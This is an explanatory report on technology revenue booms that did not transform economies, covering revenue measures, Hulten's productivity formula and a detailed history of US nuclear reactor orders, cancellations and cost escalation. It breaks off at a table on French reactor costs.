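# Technologies with rapid early revenue that never became transformative

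## What counts as a revenue boom, and what counts as transforming an economy

A revenue boom is a run of several years in which sales, orders or investment in one technology grow much faster than the economy. Railways and electricity had such booms and went on to change how most industries worked. Other booms had much less effect. American utilities ordered nuclear reactors in large numbers in the 1960s and 1970s, then cancelled many of the orders. In the 1980s companies bought expert systems, which were programs that applied a specialist's rules of thumb, and Lisp machines, the expensive workstations that many of those programs ran on. Hadoop, a software framework for spreading large data sets across many cheap computers, boomed in the 2010s. Cryptocurrency trading and mining, 3D television and virtual-reality headsets boomed at around the same time.

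Investors, officials and forecasters often treat fast revenue growth as evidence that a technology will change the economy, and in 2026 many of them reason this way about artificial intelligence. The strength of that evidence depends on how often past revenue booms were followed by large economic change and how often they were followed by very little. To count these cases, we first have to decide which figure "revenue" refers to and how big a change has to be to count as transforming an economy.

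### Revenue and the figures that resemble it

A firm recognises revenue when it delivers a good or service, regardless of when the customer signs or pays. If a customer pays $12 million on 1 December for a year's service, the firm recognises $1 million in December and $1 million in each of the next 11 months. Press reports often use other figures, which tend to be larger.

The most common measure is the run rate, which is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a full year. Newsmax's *Anthropic Aims to Nearly Triple Revenue in 2026* (2025), a Reuters story, describes it as annual revenue "extrapolated from the current sales pace". Orders are customers' promises to buy later. Gross transaction volume is the total value of trades on a marketplace or exchange, and most of that money goes to the sellers. Investment covers both the money shareholders and lenders put into firms and the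 money firms spend on plant and equipment.

These can diverge widely. For example, an invented firm called Norvik rents robots to warehouses and also runs an online market where warehouses can hire robots from other owners. Its monthly revenue rises in a straight line from zero in January to $10 million in December.

| Figure | What Norvik counts | Amount for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised revenue | $40 million of rentals, plus a 5% fee on market trades ($20 million) | $60 million |
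| Run rate | December's $10 million times twelve | $120 million |
| Gross transaction volume | Everything customers paid through the market | $400 million |
| Investment | Spending on a robot factory, out of shareholders' money | $700 million |
| Orders | Six-year rental contracts that customers may cancel | $900 million |

A reporter could truthfully publish any of these figures, though the largest is fifteen times the smallest. Each can also mislead in a different way. If Norvik's customers start to leave in January, it will never earn the $120 million. Buyers can cancel orders. Transaction volume can double because prices have doubled, even if nobody receives more service. Investment reflects what people expect, so the factory can be built even if warehouses turn out not to want the robots.

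The gap between run rate and recognised revenue also occurs at real firms. Anthropic, an AI company, had a run rate of about $71 billion on 30 September 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Its recognised revenue for the nine months to that date was $33.24 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*.

One firm's investment is another firm's revenue, so a whole chain of suppliers can boom on shareholders' money. When Norvik spends $700 million on its factory, builders and toolmakers record $700 million of genuine revenue, even though no warehouse has yet found the robots worth having. A supplier can also be one of the shareholders. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that some of the companies with which Anthropic has large computing contracts are, or will become, its shareholders. Judging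 a revenue boom therefore requires knowing who paid and where their money came from, as well as how much they paid.

### Three rungs of outcome

The lowest level of success is a lasting industry, meaning that the technology still earns substantial revenue decades later. Most inventions never get that far, but even an industry that lasts a century can have little effect outside itself.

Above it stands the general-purpose technology, a term that comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, a paper that the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 1995. They gave three criteria, which economists have since tried to turn into statistical tests:

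- **Pervasiveness.** The technology spreads to most sectors of the economy.
- **Improvement.** It keeps getting better, and cheaper to use, long after its introduction.
- **Innovational complementarities.** It makes invention more productive in the industries that use it. Their inventions then raise demand for the core technology, which gives its makers reason to improve it again.

The last criterion is the hardest to meet, because many products are widespread and steadily improving but prompt little invention by their users. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of technologies that meet it. The computer led to office software, cash machines and the routing equipment of the internet. Reliable electricity made it possible to melt scrap steel in arc furnaces. The resulting invention can even be a form of organisation, such as the joint-stock company,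 which merchants used to finance voyages of the three-masted sailing ship.

The highest level is transformative technology, which AI forecasters define as technology that brings economic change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Baily and colleagues reproduce a list of sixteen general-purpose technologies, adapted from a 2005 book by Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, in which the factory system, the steam engine and the railway are separate entries. The industrial revolution drew on all three, so even a textbook general-purpose technology may supply only part of a transformation.

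A technology can succeed by one measure and fall short by a more demanding one. The light bulb has supported an industry since the nineteenth century, yet economists use it as the standard example of an invention with a limited effect on growth. The computer and the internet are both listed as general-purpose technologies, but Baily and colleagues describe the present as an era of modest productivity growth, even with mature cloud computing and smartphones. Anyone who says that a boom "failed" therefore has to specify the measure, because some of these technologies still have a market, as nuclear power does, and others, such as the Lisp machine, do not.

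### From sales to productivity

Revenue is price times quantity. It measures what buyers spent on a technology, and they would otherwise have spent much of that money on something else. Revenue can shrink as a technology succeeds if the price falls faster than the quantity grows. Some technologies on the list of general-purpose technologies, such as writing, which had no vendor, had hardly any revenue.

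Even so, sales do carry some information about economic effect, and a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978 gives the exact link under ideal conditions. Suppose that one industry becomes more productive, meaning that it gets more output from the same inputs. To a first approximation, the gain in productivity for the whole economy equals that industry's sales as a share of GDP, times the productivity gain within the industry:

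$$\frac{\Delta \text{TFP}}{\text{TFP}} \;\approx\; \frac{p_i\,y_i}{\text{GDP}} \times \frac{\Delta A_i}{A_i}$$

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of all inputs combined. Industry *i* has price *p*, output *y* and productivity *A*. Economists call the industry's sales share its Domar weight.

The reasoning is short. After a 1% gain the industry can make what it made before with about 1% fewer inputs. Under competition its sales just cover its costs, so the inputs that it no longer needs are worth 1% of its sales, and they are free to produce something else. The weight is sales, and not the narrower value added that goes into GDP, because the saving includes materials bought from other industries. (Sales shares across an economy therefore sum to more than 100%: flour counts once when the miller sells it and again inside the price of bread.)

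Annual sales of 0.5% of GDP would be a very large boom for a young technology. If the industry's productivity then rose by 20%, the gain to the economy would be 0.5% × 20% = 0.1% of GDP. In a country with a GDP of $30 trillion, that is a gain of $30 billion a year on sales of $150 billion, which is substantial but too small to notice in the national accounts. In an example in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025), by contrast, spending on the affected technology is one fifth of GDP, so a productivity change of only 10% moves GDP by about 2% in the long run, once the whole economy has adjusted.

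Sales give only one of the two numbers in the multiplication. If an industry takes 1% of GDP and makes nobody more productive, the result is zero, however fast its sales grow. A small industry also cannot reach the top rung by this route. By the formula, an industry at 0.5% of GDP would need a productivity gain of 2,000% to raise the economy's output by even 10%, and the formula shouldn't be trusted for gains anywhere near that large.

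Large changes are in fact the best-understood weakness of the formula. It holds the sales share fixed, but a big productivity change moves the share. *Sector-Specific Substitution and the Effect of Sectoral Shocks* (2025) adds the next term of the approximation, which depends on how the share responds. Writing λ for the sales share and *Y* for GDP:

$$\Delta \ln Y \;\approx\; \lambda_i\,\Delta \ln A_i \;+\; \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{d\lambda_i}{d\ln A_i}\,(\Delta \ln A_i)^2$$

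This amounts to using the average of the share before and after. If the industry in the example doubles its share to 1% because buyers want much more of its product as it improves, the gain is roughly 0.15% instead of 0.1%. If buyers need only a limited amount of the product and the industry's share halves, the gain is about 0.075%.

The correction can be large. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, Baqaee and Farhi (2019) found that it almost tripled the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output. Oil was a modest share of spending until it became scarce, and users had no ready substitute. In the long run, the same mechanism works against fast-improving industries, because spending drifts towards the sectors that improve slowly, which become bottlenecks. They estimate that this drift took 20 percentage points off cumulative productivity growth in the United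 States between 1948 and 2014. A technology that improves very fast may therefore shrink as a share of the economy.

The theorem also assumes markets that work well. *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) models an economy in which firms lack information and can default on their debts. In that economy, the effect of a shock to a sector no longer matches the sector's sales share. A sector with small sales can do a lot of harm or good, depending on its connections and how much firms have borrowed.

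The omission of new uses matters more here. A product that does not exist yet has a sales share of zero, so the formula assigns no value to its arrival. And a general-purpose technology has its main effect in the industries that buy it, so the calculation should include their sales. A tool might have sales of 0.5% of GDP and make its users 2% more productive after they have paid for it. If those users' sales equal 40% of GDP, the economy gains 0.8%, eight times the figure in the first example, but the toolmaker's accounts would not show that gain.

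Revenue also leaves out consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they did pay. Someone who would have paid $500 for a device and buys it for $200 gains $300 that no revenue figure includes. Free services are the extreme case. Revenue can also overstate a product's value, because a $400 gadget that its owner stops using after a month adds as much revenue as one used every day.

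### Gains that happen once and gains that continue

Hulten's formula concerns the level of productivity. Baily and colleagues, economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve Board, sort inventions by a separate question, whether growth also stays higher afterwards.

The light bulb is an example of an invention that raises the level of productivity once. Nearly all work needs light, so cheap bulbs made many workers more productive and reduced accidents. Productivity grew faster than usual while workplaces were adopting bulbs. Once every workplace had them, the extra growth stopped, though the gain remained. In a hypothetical example, if productivity normally grows by 2% a year and bulbs add 1% to its level over ten years, growth is about 2.1% a year for that decade and then returns to 2%.

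The electric dynamo, which turns mechanical energy into electricity, is their example of a general-purpose technology. Factories had used belts to carry power from a central steam engine to each machine. Replacing the belts with wires and motors saved energy, a gain like the light bulb's. But motors could go anywhere a wire could, and firms later laid out their factories in less centralised ways, which brought another gain. Each follow-on invention produces its own temporary burst of growth, and the bursts overlap. Improvements in the core technology also make new uses worthwhile. As transistors got cheaper, electronics went first into computers and eventually into inexpensive toys. An extra 0.1 percentage points of annual growth for fifty years leaves productivity about 5% higher, compared with 1% for the light bulb.

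The compound microscope is an example of what the paper calls inventions of methods of invention, which make research cheaper or more effective. Other examples are the DNA sequencer, the corporate laboratory and the technique for breeding hybrid corn. Their effect on growth can last longest, because it includes every later discovery that they speed up. That effect is also the least closely related to sales, and one would learn almost nothing about the importance of the microscope from the income of lens grinders.

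The categories are less clear-cut than the inventions they are named after suggest. Baily and colleagues concede in a footnote that demand from light bulbs led to central power stations, so even the bulb had effects beyond lighting. They classify generative AI as both a dynamo and a microscope, but because the technology is young, this classification is partly a forecast. They grant that the evidence is weakest for one of their criteria, widespread adoption.

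### Comparing one boom with another

To judge a new boom by old ones, a forecaster picks a reference class, the set of past cases to compare it with, and works out a base rate, the share of those cases that had a given outcome. If 40 technologies had revenue booms and 4 of them became general-purpose technologies, the base rate is 10%. Survivorship bias inflates the estimate when forgotten failures drop out of the sample. A forecaster who can recall only 10 of the 40, including all 4 successes, will estimate 40%. The list of sixteen general-purpose technologies can't be used to calculate the base rate because it contains only successes. The forecaster also has to justify the choice of reference class, since "technologies with fast early revenue" and "computing technologies with fast early revenue" may well give different rates.

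Failures are only useful for comparison if the same facts are on record for each. Every case that follows therefore closes with five measures:

1. **Peak revenue or orders**, with the kind of figure stated, since $900 million of cancellable orders and $60 million of recognised revenue can describe the same firm.
2. **That peak as a share of GDP.** This allows for inflation and for the growth of the economy between, say, 1973 and 2021. Where the peak is a sales figure, it is also the weight in Hulten's formula.
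3. **Growth in the three years before the peak**, which is roughly what an observer would have had to go on at the height of the excitement.
4. **Who paid, and from what money.** Users who buy out of their own earnings because the product helps them are better evidence of economic value than shareholders, governments or speculators.
5. **What remained ten years later**, whether revenue, equipment still in use, or ideas that survived in other products. Some peaks are too recent for the ten years to have passed, and for those the entry is provisional.

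## Civilian nuclear power: the reactor orders of the 1960s and 1970s and their cancellation

American utilities ordered 224 nuclear reactors between 1965 and 1974. In the next four years they ordered 13, and from 1979 to 2003 they ordered none. They cancelled almost half of all the reactors they ever ordered. But the ones they finished still supply about a fifth of the country's electricity, which makes this boom harder to judge than one that produced nothing lasting.

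A nuclear power station heats water by splitting uranium atoms, and the steam turns a generator much as in a coal plant. Because the fuel is cheap but the plant is expensive to build, utilities choosing between nuclear power and coal cared most about capital cost, which they quote in dollars per kilowatt of capacity. A large reactor has a capacity of about a million kilowatts, or one gigawatt (GW).

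### Oyster Creek and the turnkey contracts

The industry began as a government project. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that both promoted and licensed civilian reactors until 1974, paid part of the cost of small demonstration plants. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a history commissioned by the US Department of Energy, reports that the AEC accounted for about a fifth of all federal research spending just after the war. In 1957 Congress also capped the industry's liability for an accident. AIER's *Nuclear Power* (2026), a paper from a free-market think tank, treats that cap as instrumental to the industry's development.

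The demonstration plants worked, but several ran well over budget. Meanwhile, coal companies were cutting delivered prices by running dedicated trains to power stations, according to Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*. Engineers expected larger reactors to cost less per kilowatt, but utilities didn't want to be the first to pay for one, and the AEC showed no interest in subsidising them. Orders stopped until Congress earmarked $20 million to help. Two utilities then bought large plants at about $180 per kilowatt after the subsidy, while coal plants cost $110 to $160.

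In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for $132 per kilowatt, with no subsidy. The contract was turnkey, meaning that the manufacturer designs, builds and licenses the whole plant for a fixed price, absorbs any overrun, and hands the plant over ready to run. Because of that price and cheap fuel, Oyster Creek became the first American reactor that a utility bought simply because it expected to save money. Westinghouse, the other large manufacturer, soon offered similar terms. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, a California Institute of Technology study (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978), counts 13 turnkey plants between December 1962 and June 1966, when General Electric stopped selling them in the United States.

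Both manufacturers lost heavily on the 13 plants. The utilities reported paying $1.25 billion for them, and the builders' costs, estimated with a cost model that the AEC published in 1974, were $2.33 billion, which implies a combined loss of $1.08 billion. Oyster Creek sold for $91 million and cost perhaps $170 million. Montgomery and Quirk call these loss estimates educated guesses at best, because the model had predicted other plants' costs poorly. However, letters from executives at the two companies also suggested a loss of about $1 billion.

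Accounts differ on why the manufacturers sold so cheaply. In one, General Electric's engineers knew that they would lose money on the first plant but hoped to break even over three, as their builders gained experience. Westinghouse then had to match the price. Montgomery and Quirk doubt this account because most of the cost problems arose after 1966. Labour costs, for example, rose by about 5% a year before 1967 and by 30% a year afterwards, and nothing suggests that the manufacturers could foresee this any better than the utilities could. They suggest that the turnkey plants were in effect privately funded demonstration projects. The manufacturers took the risk that large reactors wouldn't work. Once they had shown that the reactors did work, they returned the risk of rising costs to the utilities, which could pass it on to their customers. In either account, the seller set the price of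 $132 per kilowatt to open a market, so it was a poor guide to what the next reactor would cost.

### Two waves of orders

Utilities were slow to respond at first. They ordered no reactors in 1964, seven in 1965, and 49 over the next two years. The counts below come from the *Annual Energy Review 2003*, compiled by the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical office of the US Department of Energy.

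| Year | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled | Operable at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–62 | 18 | 0 | 9 |
| 1963 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| 1964 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| 1965 | 7 | 0 | 13 |
| 1966 | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| 1967 | 29 | 0 | 15 |
| 1968 | 16 | 0 | 13 |
| 1969 | 9 | 0 | 17 |
| 1970 | 14 | 0 | 20 |
| 1971 | 21 | 0 | 22 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 27 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 55 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 57 |
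| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 63 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 67 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 70 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 69 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 71 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 75 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 78 |
| 1983–95 | 0 | 23 | 109 |
| **Total** | **259** | **124** | |

Other counts differ a little. Montgomery and Quirk have 37 orders in 1973, for instance, where EIA has 42.

By 1969 the first wave of plants was behind schedule. Davis (2018), in *New Reports?*, quotes the AEC's annual report on the industry for that year. The AEC expected only two of the thirteen plants due in 1969 and 1970 to open on time. It blamed the delays mainly on a shortage of skilled labour and on builders who had never built a nuclear plant, but also on late deliveries of reactor vessels and slow licensing. Costs had risen by 25 to 30%. Some utilities hurriedly ordered coal plants or gas turbines to cover the gap, and reactor orders fell to nine.

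The second wave is more surprising, because by then utilities could see that reactors were late and over budget. Many in the industry thought these problems were temporary. In September 1970 the president of Westinghouse Power Systems blamed the delays on the rush of orders in 1966 and 1967, and predicted that plants would soon take a steady five years from order to operation. Coal was also becoming less attractive. New air-quality rules made coal plants expensive or impossible to build in many areas, and a 1969 mine-safety law pushed up the price of coal, which had hardly changed for years. Utilities ordered 38 reactors in 1972 and 42 in 1973. The oil embargo that began late in 1973 seemed to confirm their judgement.

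In the second half of 1974, utilities deferred about half of their nuclear projects, according to an AEC report quoted in ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. In 1975 they ordered four reactors and cancelled 13. They placed the last two orders in 1978.

### Why utilities bought so much so early

Turnkey contracts covered only seven of the reactors that utilities ordered in 1966 and 1967. The others had no guaranteed price, yet their buyers expected to pay about the same. Montgomery and Quirk collected utilities' January 1967 cost estimates for plants ordered in 1966, which averaged $126 per kilowatt for turnkey plants and $122 for the rest. A fixed price normally includes a premium for the seller's risk, so a plant without a fixed price should look cheaper only if its buyer might end up paying more. The turnkey price included a hidden subsidy, but the other buyers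 treated it as a forecast of cost. Their plants eventually cost several times as much. The AEC was no better informed. Its first published estimate, commissioned in 1968, was about $135 per kilowatt and assumed zero inflation. By January 1971 its estimate was $350.

Utilities were slow to get better information because reactors took so long to build. The earliest commercial plants weren't complete until 1968 and 1969. Gillespie and colleagues calculate that utilities had already ordered 70 GW by the time the first full-scale example of each of the two main designs was running. About half the utilities that invested in nuclear power bought only one reactor, so they had no chance to learn from their own mistakes.

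Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian made over-optimism a main theme of their book *Light Water* (1978), which Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance* quotes at length. They wrote that for many people the promise of cheap nuclear electricity "became reality in 1963", the year of the Oyster Creek announcement. By then two companies had only agreed on terms, but predictions of cheap power had circulated since 1945, and the signed contract looked like proof. The blog's author, who favours nuclear power, replies that much of the optimism was technically justified and that the early experts had promised only that nuclear power would compete with coal, which is a weaker claim than that it would be cheap.

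Montgomery and Quirk also partly defend the utilities. In 1970 nobody could yet compare estimated costs with final costs for a normal commercial plant, and the two subsidised plants had apparently been finished on time and under budget. But there had been warnings. In 1967 General Electric admitted in its annual report that commitments it had made to win over customers were still hurting its earnings. The president of the National Coal Association pointed out what this implied about turnkey prices, but he was not neutral, since coal competed with nuclear power.

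Utilities also had less reason than ordinary firms to worry about cost overruns. State regulators set their electricity prices to cover costs and give a fair return on the capital they had invested (the rate base). At an allowed return of 8%, a $200 million plant would earn its owner $16 million a year, twice as much as a $100 million plant. An expensive reactor could therefore be more profitable than a cheap coal plant with the same output. AIER calls this a de facto insurance policy for companies that committed to an experimental technology. The orders are also weaker evidence of the reactors' value than they would be if the buyers had been risking their own money.

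Utilities were also planning for fast growth. They had to order a reactor most of a decade before they needed it, so small errors in the forecast growth rate compounded. Suppose a utility with 10 GW of plant expects demand to grow by 7% a year. It will need almost 20 GW in ten years, so it orders another 10 GW. If demand grows by only 2.2% a year, it will need 12.4 GW, and about three quarters of what it ordered will be surplus. EIA's figures imply that American electricity generation grew by about 2.2% a year between 1973 and 1983.

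### What ended the boom

*Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives five main reasons, starting with the sharp fall in demand growth since 1974. The others are the difficulty of financing construction, slow regulation, doubts about the future of nuclear power, and shortages of materials and skilled workers. EIA's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) also cited demand, finance and regulation.

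Slowing demand fits the timing well. Orders fell from 28 in 1974 to four in 1975, just after energy prices jumped and the economy went into recession. It also explains why utilities didn't order coal plants instead, as they should have if their only objection to reactors was that they were too expensive. Montgomery and Quirk found that coal orders also stayed low in 1975 and 1976.

Utilities struggled to finance reactors partly because disappointing sales left them with less money to build. Borrowing also became more expensive, as the yield on the safest corporate bonds rose from 5.5% in 1967 to 8.8% in 1975. Interest matters more for a reactor than for most investments because the owner pays it for years before selling any electricity. By the late 1970s, it made up nearly 30% of the cost of a new plant, up from about 17%. Utilities could ask their regulators for higher prices, but regulators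 sometimes refused. In March 1973, a Georgia utility deferred two reactors after its regulator turned down a price increase.

Critics of regulation argue that it made reactors slower and more expensive to build. The 1971 Calvert Cliffs ruling by a federal court required the AEC to consider every environmental effect of a plant before licensing it. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 10.5 months for utilities that applied in 1966 to 37.7 months for those that applied in 1970. Some of the delay came from opponents who intervened in the hearings. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) links longer licensing times to interventions by state governments. It also finds that reactors with slower licensing later had fewer minor safety incidents, so the delay may have improved safety somewhat. But opponents can't account for all of the delay, because waits for uncontested permits also rose, from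 8.7 months to 28.3, although only three of the 1970 applications were uncontested. Montgomery and Quirk conclude that the number of applications overwhelmed the AEC's reviewers, at least until 1970.

Regulation does not easily explain when orders collapsed. Utilities tripled their annual orders between 1970 and 1973, while the 1970 applicants were still waiting for permits. If delay alone had deterred utilities, orders should have fallen sooner. Regulation is more plausible as one reason reactors became so expensive, but the causes of that expense are a separate dispute.

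Bupp and Derian argued that public distrust was the principal cause of the industry's decline. In their view, the way business and government had managed the technology led many citizens to associate it with what they disliked and distrusted about their societies. This is difficult to test, because distrust could have worked through hearings and lawsuits, and would then show up in the data as delay and cost. But distrust can't easily explain why utilities also cut back on coal.

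The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, came too late to have caused the fall in orders. Utilities ordered only two reactors in 1978, and by the end of that year they had already cancelled 53 of the 124 that they would eventually cancel. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, similarly put 40% of cancellations before the accident. The accident may well have contributed to the other 60%, since it led to new safety rules that applied even to half-built reactors, but interest rates and weak demand were still hurting the same projects.

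Most likely, slower demand and tight finance stopped the orders in 1974 and 1975, and high costs prevented a recovery. In 1984 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment said that no utility would seriously consider nuclear power. It gave the example of a reactor in Washington State whose owner had stopped work when it was 60% complete, after spending $2.1 billion.

### How large a share failed

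Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell (2024), in *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage*, calculate a failure rate of 45% for American nuclear plans between 1972 and 1982. This is the share of planned capacity that was never built, so larger reactors count for more. They use the rate as an optimistic benchmark for carbon capture, where the failure rate was 88%.

Counting reactors gives somewhat different results. Utilities had cancelled 101 of 259 (39%) by the end of 1982 and eventually cancelled 48%. None of these rates counts a plant as a failure if its owner finished it at three times the expected cost. Utilities had placed 176 of the 259 orders before 1973, although Kazlou and colleagues describe nuclear power as a technology that developed in the wake of the oil crises of the 1970s.

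In *Beyond Aggregate Failure Rates*, Aksoy, Böse and colleagues argue that a single overall figure hides when the trend in cancellations changed, the reasons utilities gave and the economic conditions they faced. They are therefore studying the cancellations reactor by reactor. Their objection seems right, since utilities cancelled 46 reactors between 1974 and 1978 and another 60 between 1979 and 1984, a period that began with the accident at Three Mile Island. A forecaster who applies the 45% figure to another technology assumes it will face a similar series of shocks.

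### What remained

Nuclear power supplied 4.5% of American electricity in 1973, at the height of the boom, and 19.5% in 1988. Its share has stayed near that level since. AIER gives the current share as 19% in the United States and 10% worldwide. France kept building reactors after American utilities had stopped, and has generated well over half of its electricity from them for decades.

The American programme fell far short of its orders. Gillespie and colleagues count 222 GW of orders in the 12 years after the first private one, but the whole fleet's capacity in 2000 was 97.9 GW. By 1978 the AEC's projections had been wrong so often that Montgomery and Quirk declined to make their own.

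Still, there is a good case for calling nuclear power a success. Early in 1975, 24 utilities with reactors told a trade journal that the reactors had saved their customers more than $750 million in the previous year, and had saved the equivalent of 247 million barrels of oil. American reactors produced 53.5% of their maximum possible output in 1973 and 90.3% in 2002, so total output kept growing long after the number of reactors peaked in 1990. Half a century after the boom in orders, nuclear power still supplies about a fifth of American electricity.

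Nuclear power therefore clearly became a lasting industry, but not a general-purpose technology. A general-purpose technology has to prompt invention among the people who use it, and a factory can't do anything with electricity from a reactor that it couldn't do with electricity from coal. Much cheaper electricity could have changed other industries, but nuclear power never provided it in the United States. Even the utilities' own estimate of $750 million, in a year of very high oil prices, was only about 0.05% of GDP.

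Nuclear power may yet revive. Developers are promoting small modular reactors and new large ones, and owners are extending the lives of old plants. In 2024 Constellation Energy announced that it would restart the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, had made a similar decision in 2002 about a reactor it shut down in 1985. The Cato Institute's *Next Nuclear Renaissance* predicts that this revival will go like the one around the start of the century, which produced few orders, all of which went badly. A successful revival would enlarge the existing industry, but it wouldn't by itself make nuclear power transformative.

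### The five measures

Utilities ordered reactors years before paying for them, so the value of the peak year's orders has to be an estimate. In January 1975 utilities expected the plants that they had ordered in 1973 to cost $583 per kilowatt on average. With 42 reactors of about a million kilowatts each, and a GDP of about $1.43 trillion in 1973:

$$42 \times 1{,}000{,}000\ \text{kW} \times \$583/\text{kW} \approx \$24.5\ \text{billion} \qquad \frac{\$24.5\ \text{billion}}{\$1.43\ \text{trillion}} \approx 1.7\%$$

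At the $420 per kilowatt that utilities estimated in January 1973 for the previous year's orders, the share would be 1.2%. Both figures include the inflation utilities expected during construction, so they somewhat overstate the share.

1. **Peak revenue or orders.** Orders for 42 reactors in 1973, worth roughly $25 billion as complete plants.
2. **Share of GDP.** About 1.7% for orders. Plants that actually entered service in 1974 had cost a little over $3 billion, or about 0.2% of GDP, which is closer to a revenue figure.
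3. **Growth in the three years before the peak.** Orders tripled from 14 to 42, which is 44% a year. In dollars they grew about eightfold, because the expected cost per kilowatt had risen from $217 to $583. Much of the growth in value therefore came from reactors getting more expensive.
4. **Who paid, and from what money.** Utilities paid, largely with borrowed money that they expected to recover from customers through regulated prices. Shareholders of General Electric and Westinghouse covered about $1 billion of the turnkey plants, and the government funded much of the early research. Most of the cost of cancellations fell on electricity customers and taxpayers, who had little say in the decisions, according to *Nuclear plant cancellations* (1983), an article in the journal *Energy*.
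5. **What remained ten years later.** In 1983 the United States had 81 operable reactors with a capacity of 63 GW, which supplied 12.7% of its electricity. Dozens more were under construction, and utilities had ordered no new ones for five years.

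## Why reactors grew more expensive: the dispute over negative learning

Most manufactured goods get cheaper as firms make more of them, but American reactors got more expensive. In inflation-adjusted dollars, the last one cost about seven times as much per kilowatt as the first, according to *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012). These are overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction.

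Some researchers concluded that reactors show negative learning, meaning that the more of them an industry builds, the more the next one costs. If they are right, no number of early orders could have made nuclear power cheap enough to change other industries. Others attribute the rising costs to the way the United States built its reactors.

### What a learning curve measures

A learning curve relates the cost of a unit to the number that the industry has built so far. In its usual form,

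$$C(x) = C(1)\,x^{-b}$$

where *C(x)* is the cost of the *x*th unit and *b* determines how fast the cost changes. Doubling *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), whatever the starting point. The learning rate is the percentage fall in cost with each doubling:

$$LR = 1 - 2^{-b}$$

If *b* is 0.322, each doubling multiplies the cost by 0.8, so the learning rate is 20%. If *b* is −0.263, each doubling multiplies the cost by 1.2, so the learning rate is −20%. The first unit in the table costs $100.

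| Learning rate | 1st unit | 2nd | 4th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $100 | $80 | $64 | $51 |
| −20% | $100 | $120 | $144 | $173 |
| −115% | $100 | $215 | $462 | $994 |

The bottom row is the American record. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) estimated a learning rate of −115% from the overnight costs of 107 American plants, with *x* measured in total capacity built. Forecasters have still continued to assume positive rates, usually between 1% and 10%. Utilities also underestimated their own costs. Among plants begun after 1970, overnight cost overruns averaged 241%, so a typical plant cost more than three times what its owner had expected, even before interest.

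A learning curve can't show why costs changed, however. Cumulative output can only rise, and wages, safety requirements and reactor size rose over the same years. Suppose that experience cuts the cost of a reactor by 10% each time cumulative output doubles, that new rules add 10% a year, and that output takes three years to double. Over those three years the rules multiply the cost by 1.33 and experience multiplies it by 0.9, so the cost rises by 20%. Fitting the formula to these figures would give a learning rate of −20%, even though the builders were learning throughout.

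The earliest regressions on American plants found roughly this pattern. Charles Komanoff in 1981 and Martin Zimmerman in 1982 both reported that experience lowered costs, while a time trend, representing stricter regulation, raised them. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque point out that both men recognised their estimates might be biased, because experience and the time trend rose together so closely. Komanoff found that a reactor twice as large cost 13% less per kilowatt, but Zimmerman and several later researchers found that larger reactors cost more.

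Later studies found learning only where the utility managed construction itself. One explanation is that experienced outside builders did learn, but had enough market power to keep the savings. Another is that utilities often paid builders their costs plus a fee, which gave them little reason to economise. In either case, builders could have become better at the work without lowering the price utilities paid.

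### France: the same reactors under one builder

France was a better test, because it lacked most of the features that people blamed for the American increase. Électricité de France (EDF), the state-owned utility, built 58 reactors of one basic type, nearly all based on Westinghouse designs. EDF managed construction itself, faced stable regulation and allowed design changes only between series. Marcel Boiteux, who ran EDF, recalled that engineers with a clever improvement had to save it for a later series, because "right now, we change nothing". French reactors took 76 months to build on average, compared with 108 months in a sample of American ones.

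Grubler (2009) showed in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* that French reactors grew more expensive to build. Nobody had published costs for individual reactors, so he estimated them from EDF's total construction spending in each year, which had appeared in two official reports. He assumed that spending on a reactor rises to a peak partway through construction and then falls, and he divided each year's total among the reactors being built accordingly. He ran the calculation with 24 combinations of spending patterns, dates and data.

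Grubler's best estimate, in 1998 francs, was about 4,200 per kilowatt for reactors built in the mid-1970s, 7,000 by 1984, 10,000 by 1990 and 14,500 for the last four, or about 3.5 times the mid-1970s figure. The cost of running the reactors hardly changed after 1984. The published version, *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (Grubler 2010), is subtitled "A case of negative learning by doing". Even EDF's reactors got more expensive, so the American system can hardly be the whole explanation for rising costs.

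Two years later, the Cour des Comptes, France's national audit office, cast doubt on the size of the French increase by publishing what EDF had actually spent on each pair of reactors. Using those figures, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that overnight cost had risen only 1.5 times between the first pair and the last. Grubler's estimates were close for the early reactors but much too high for the late ones. The table gives the simple average of the audited costs in each series, alongside Grubler's building times.

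| Series | Reactors | Size (MW) | Months to build | Cost per kW (2010 euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
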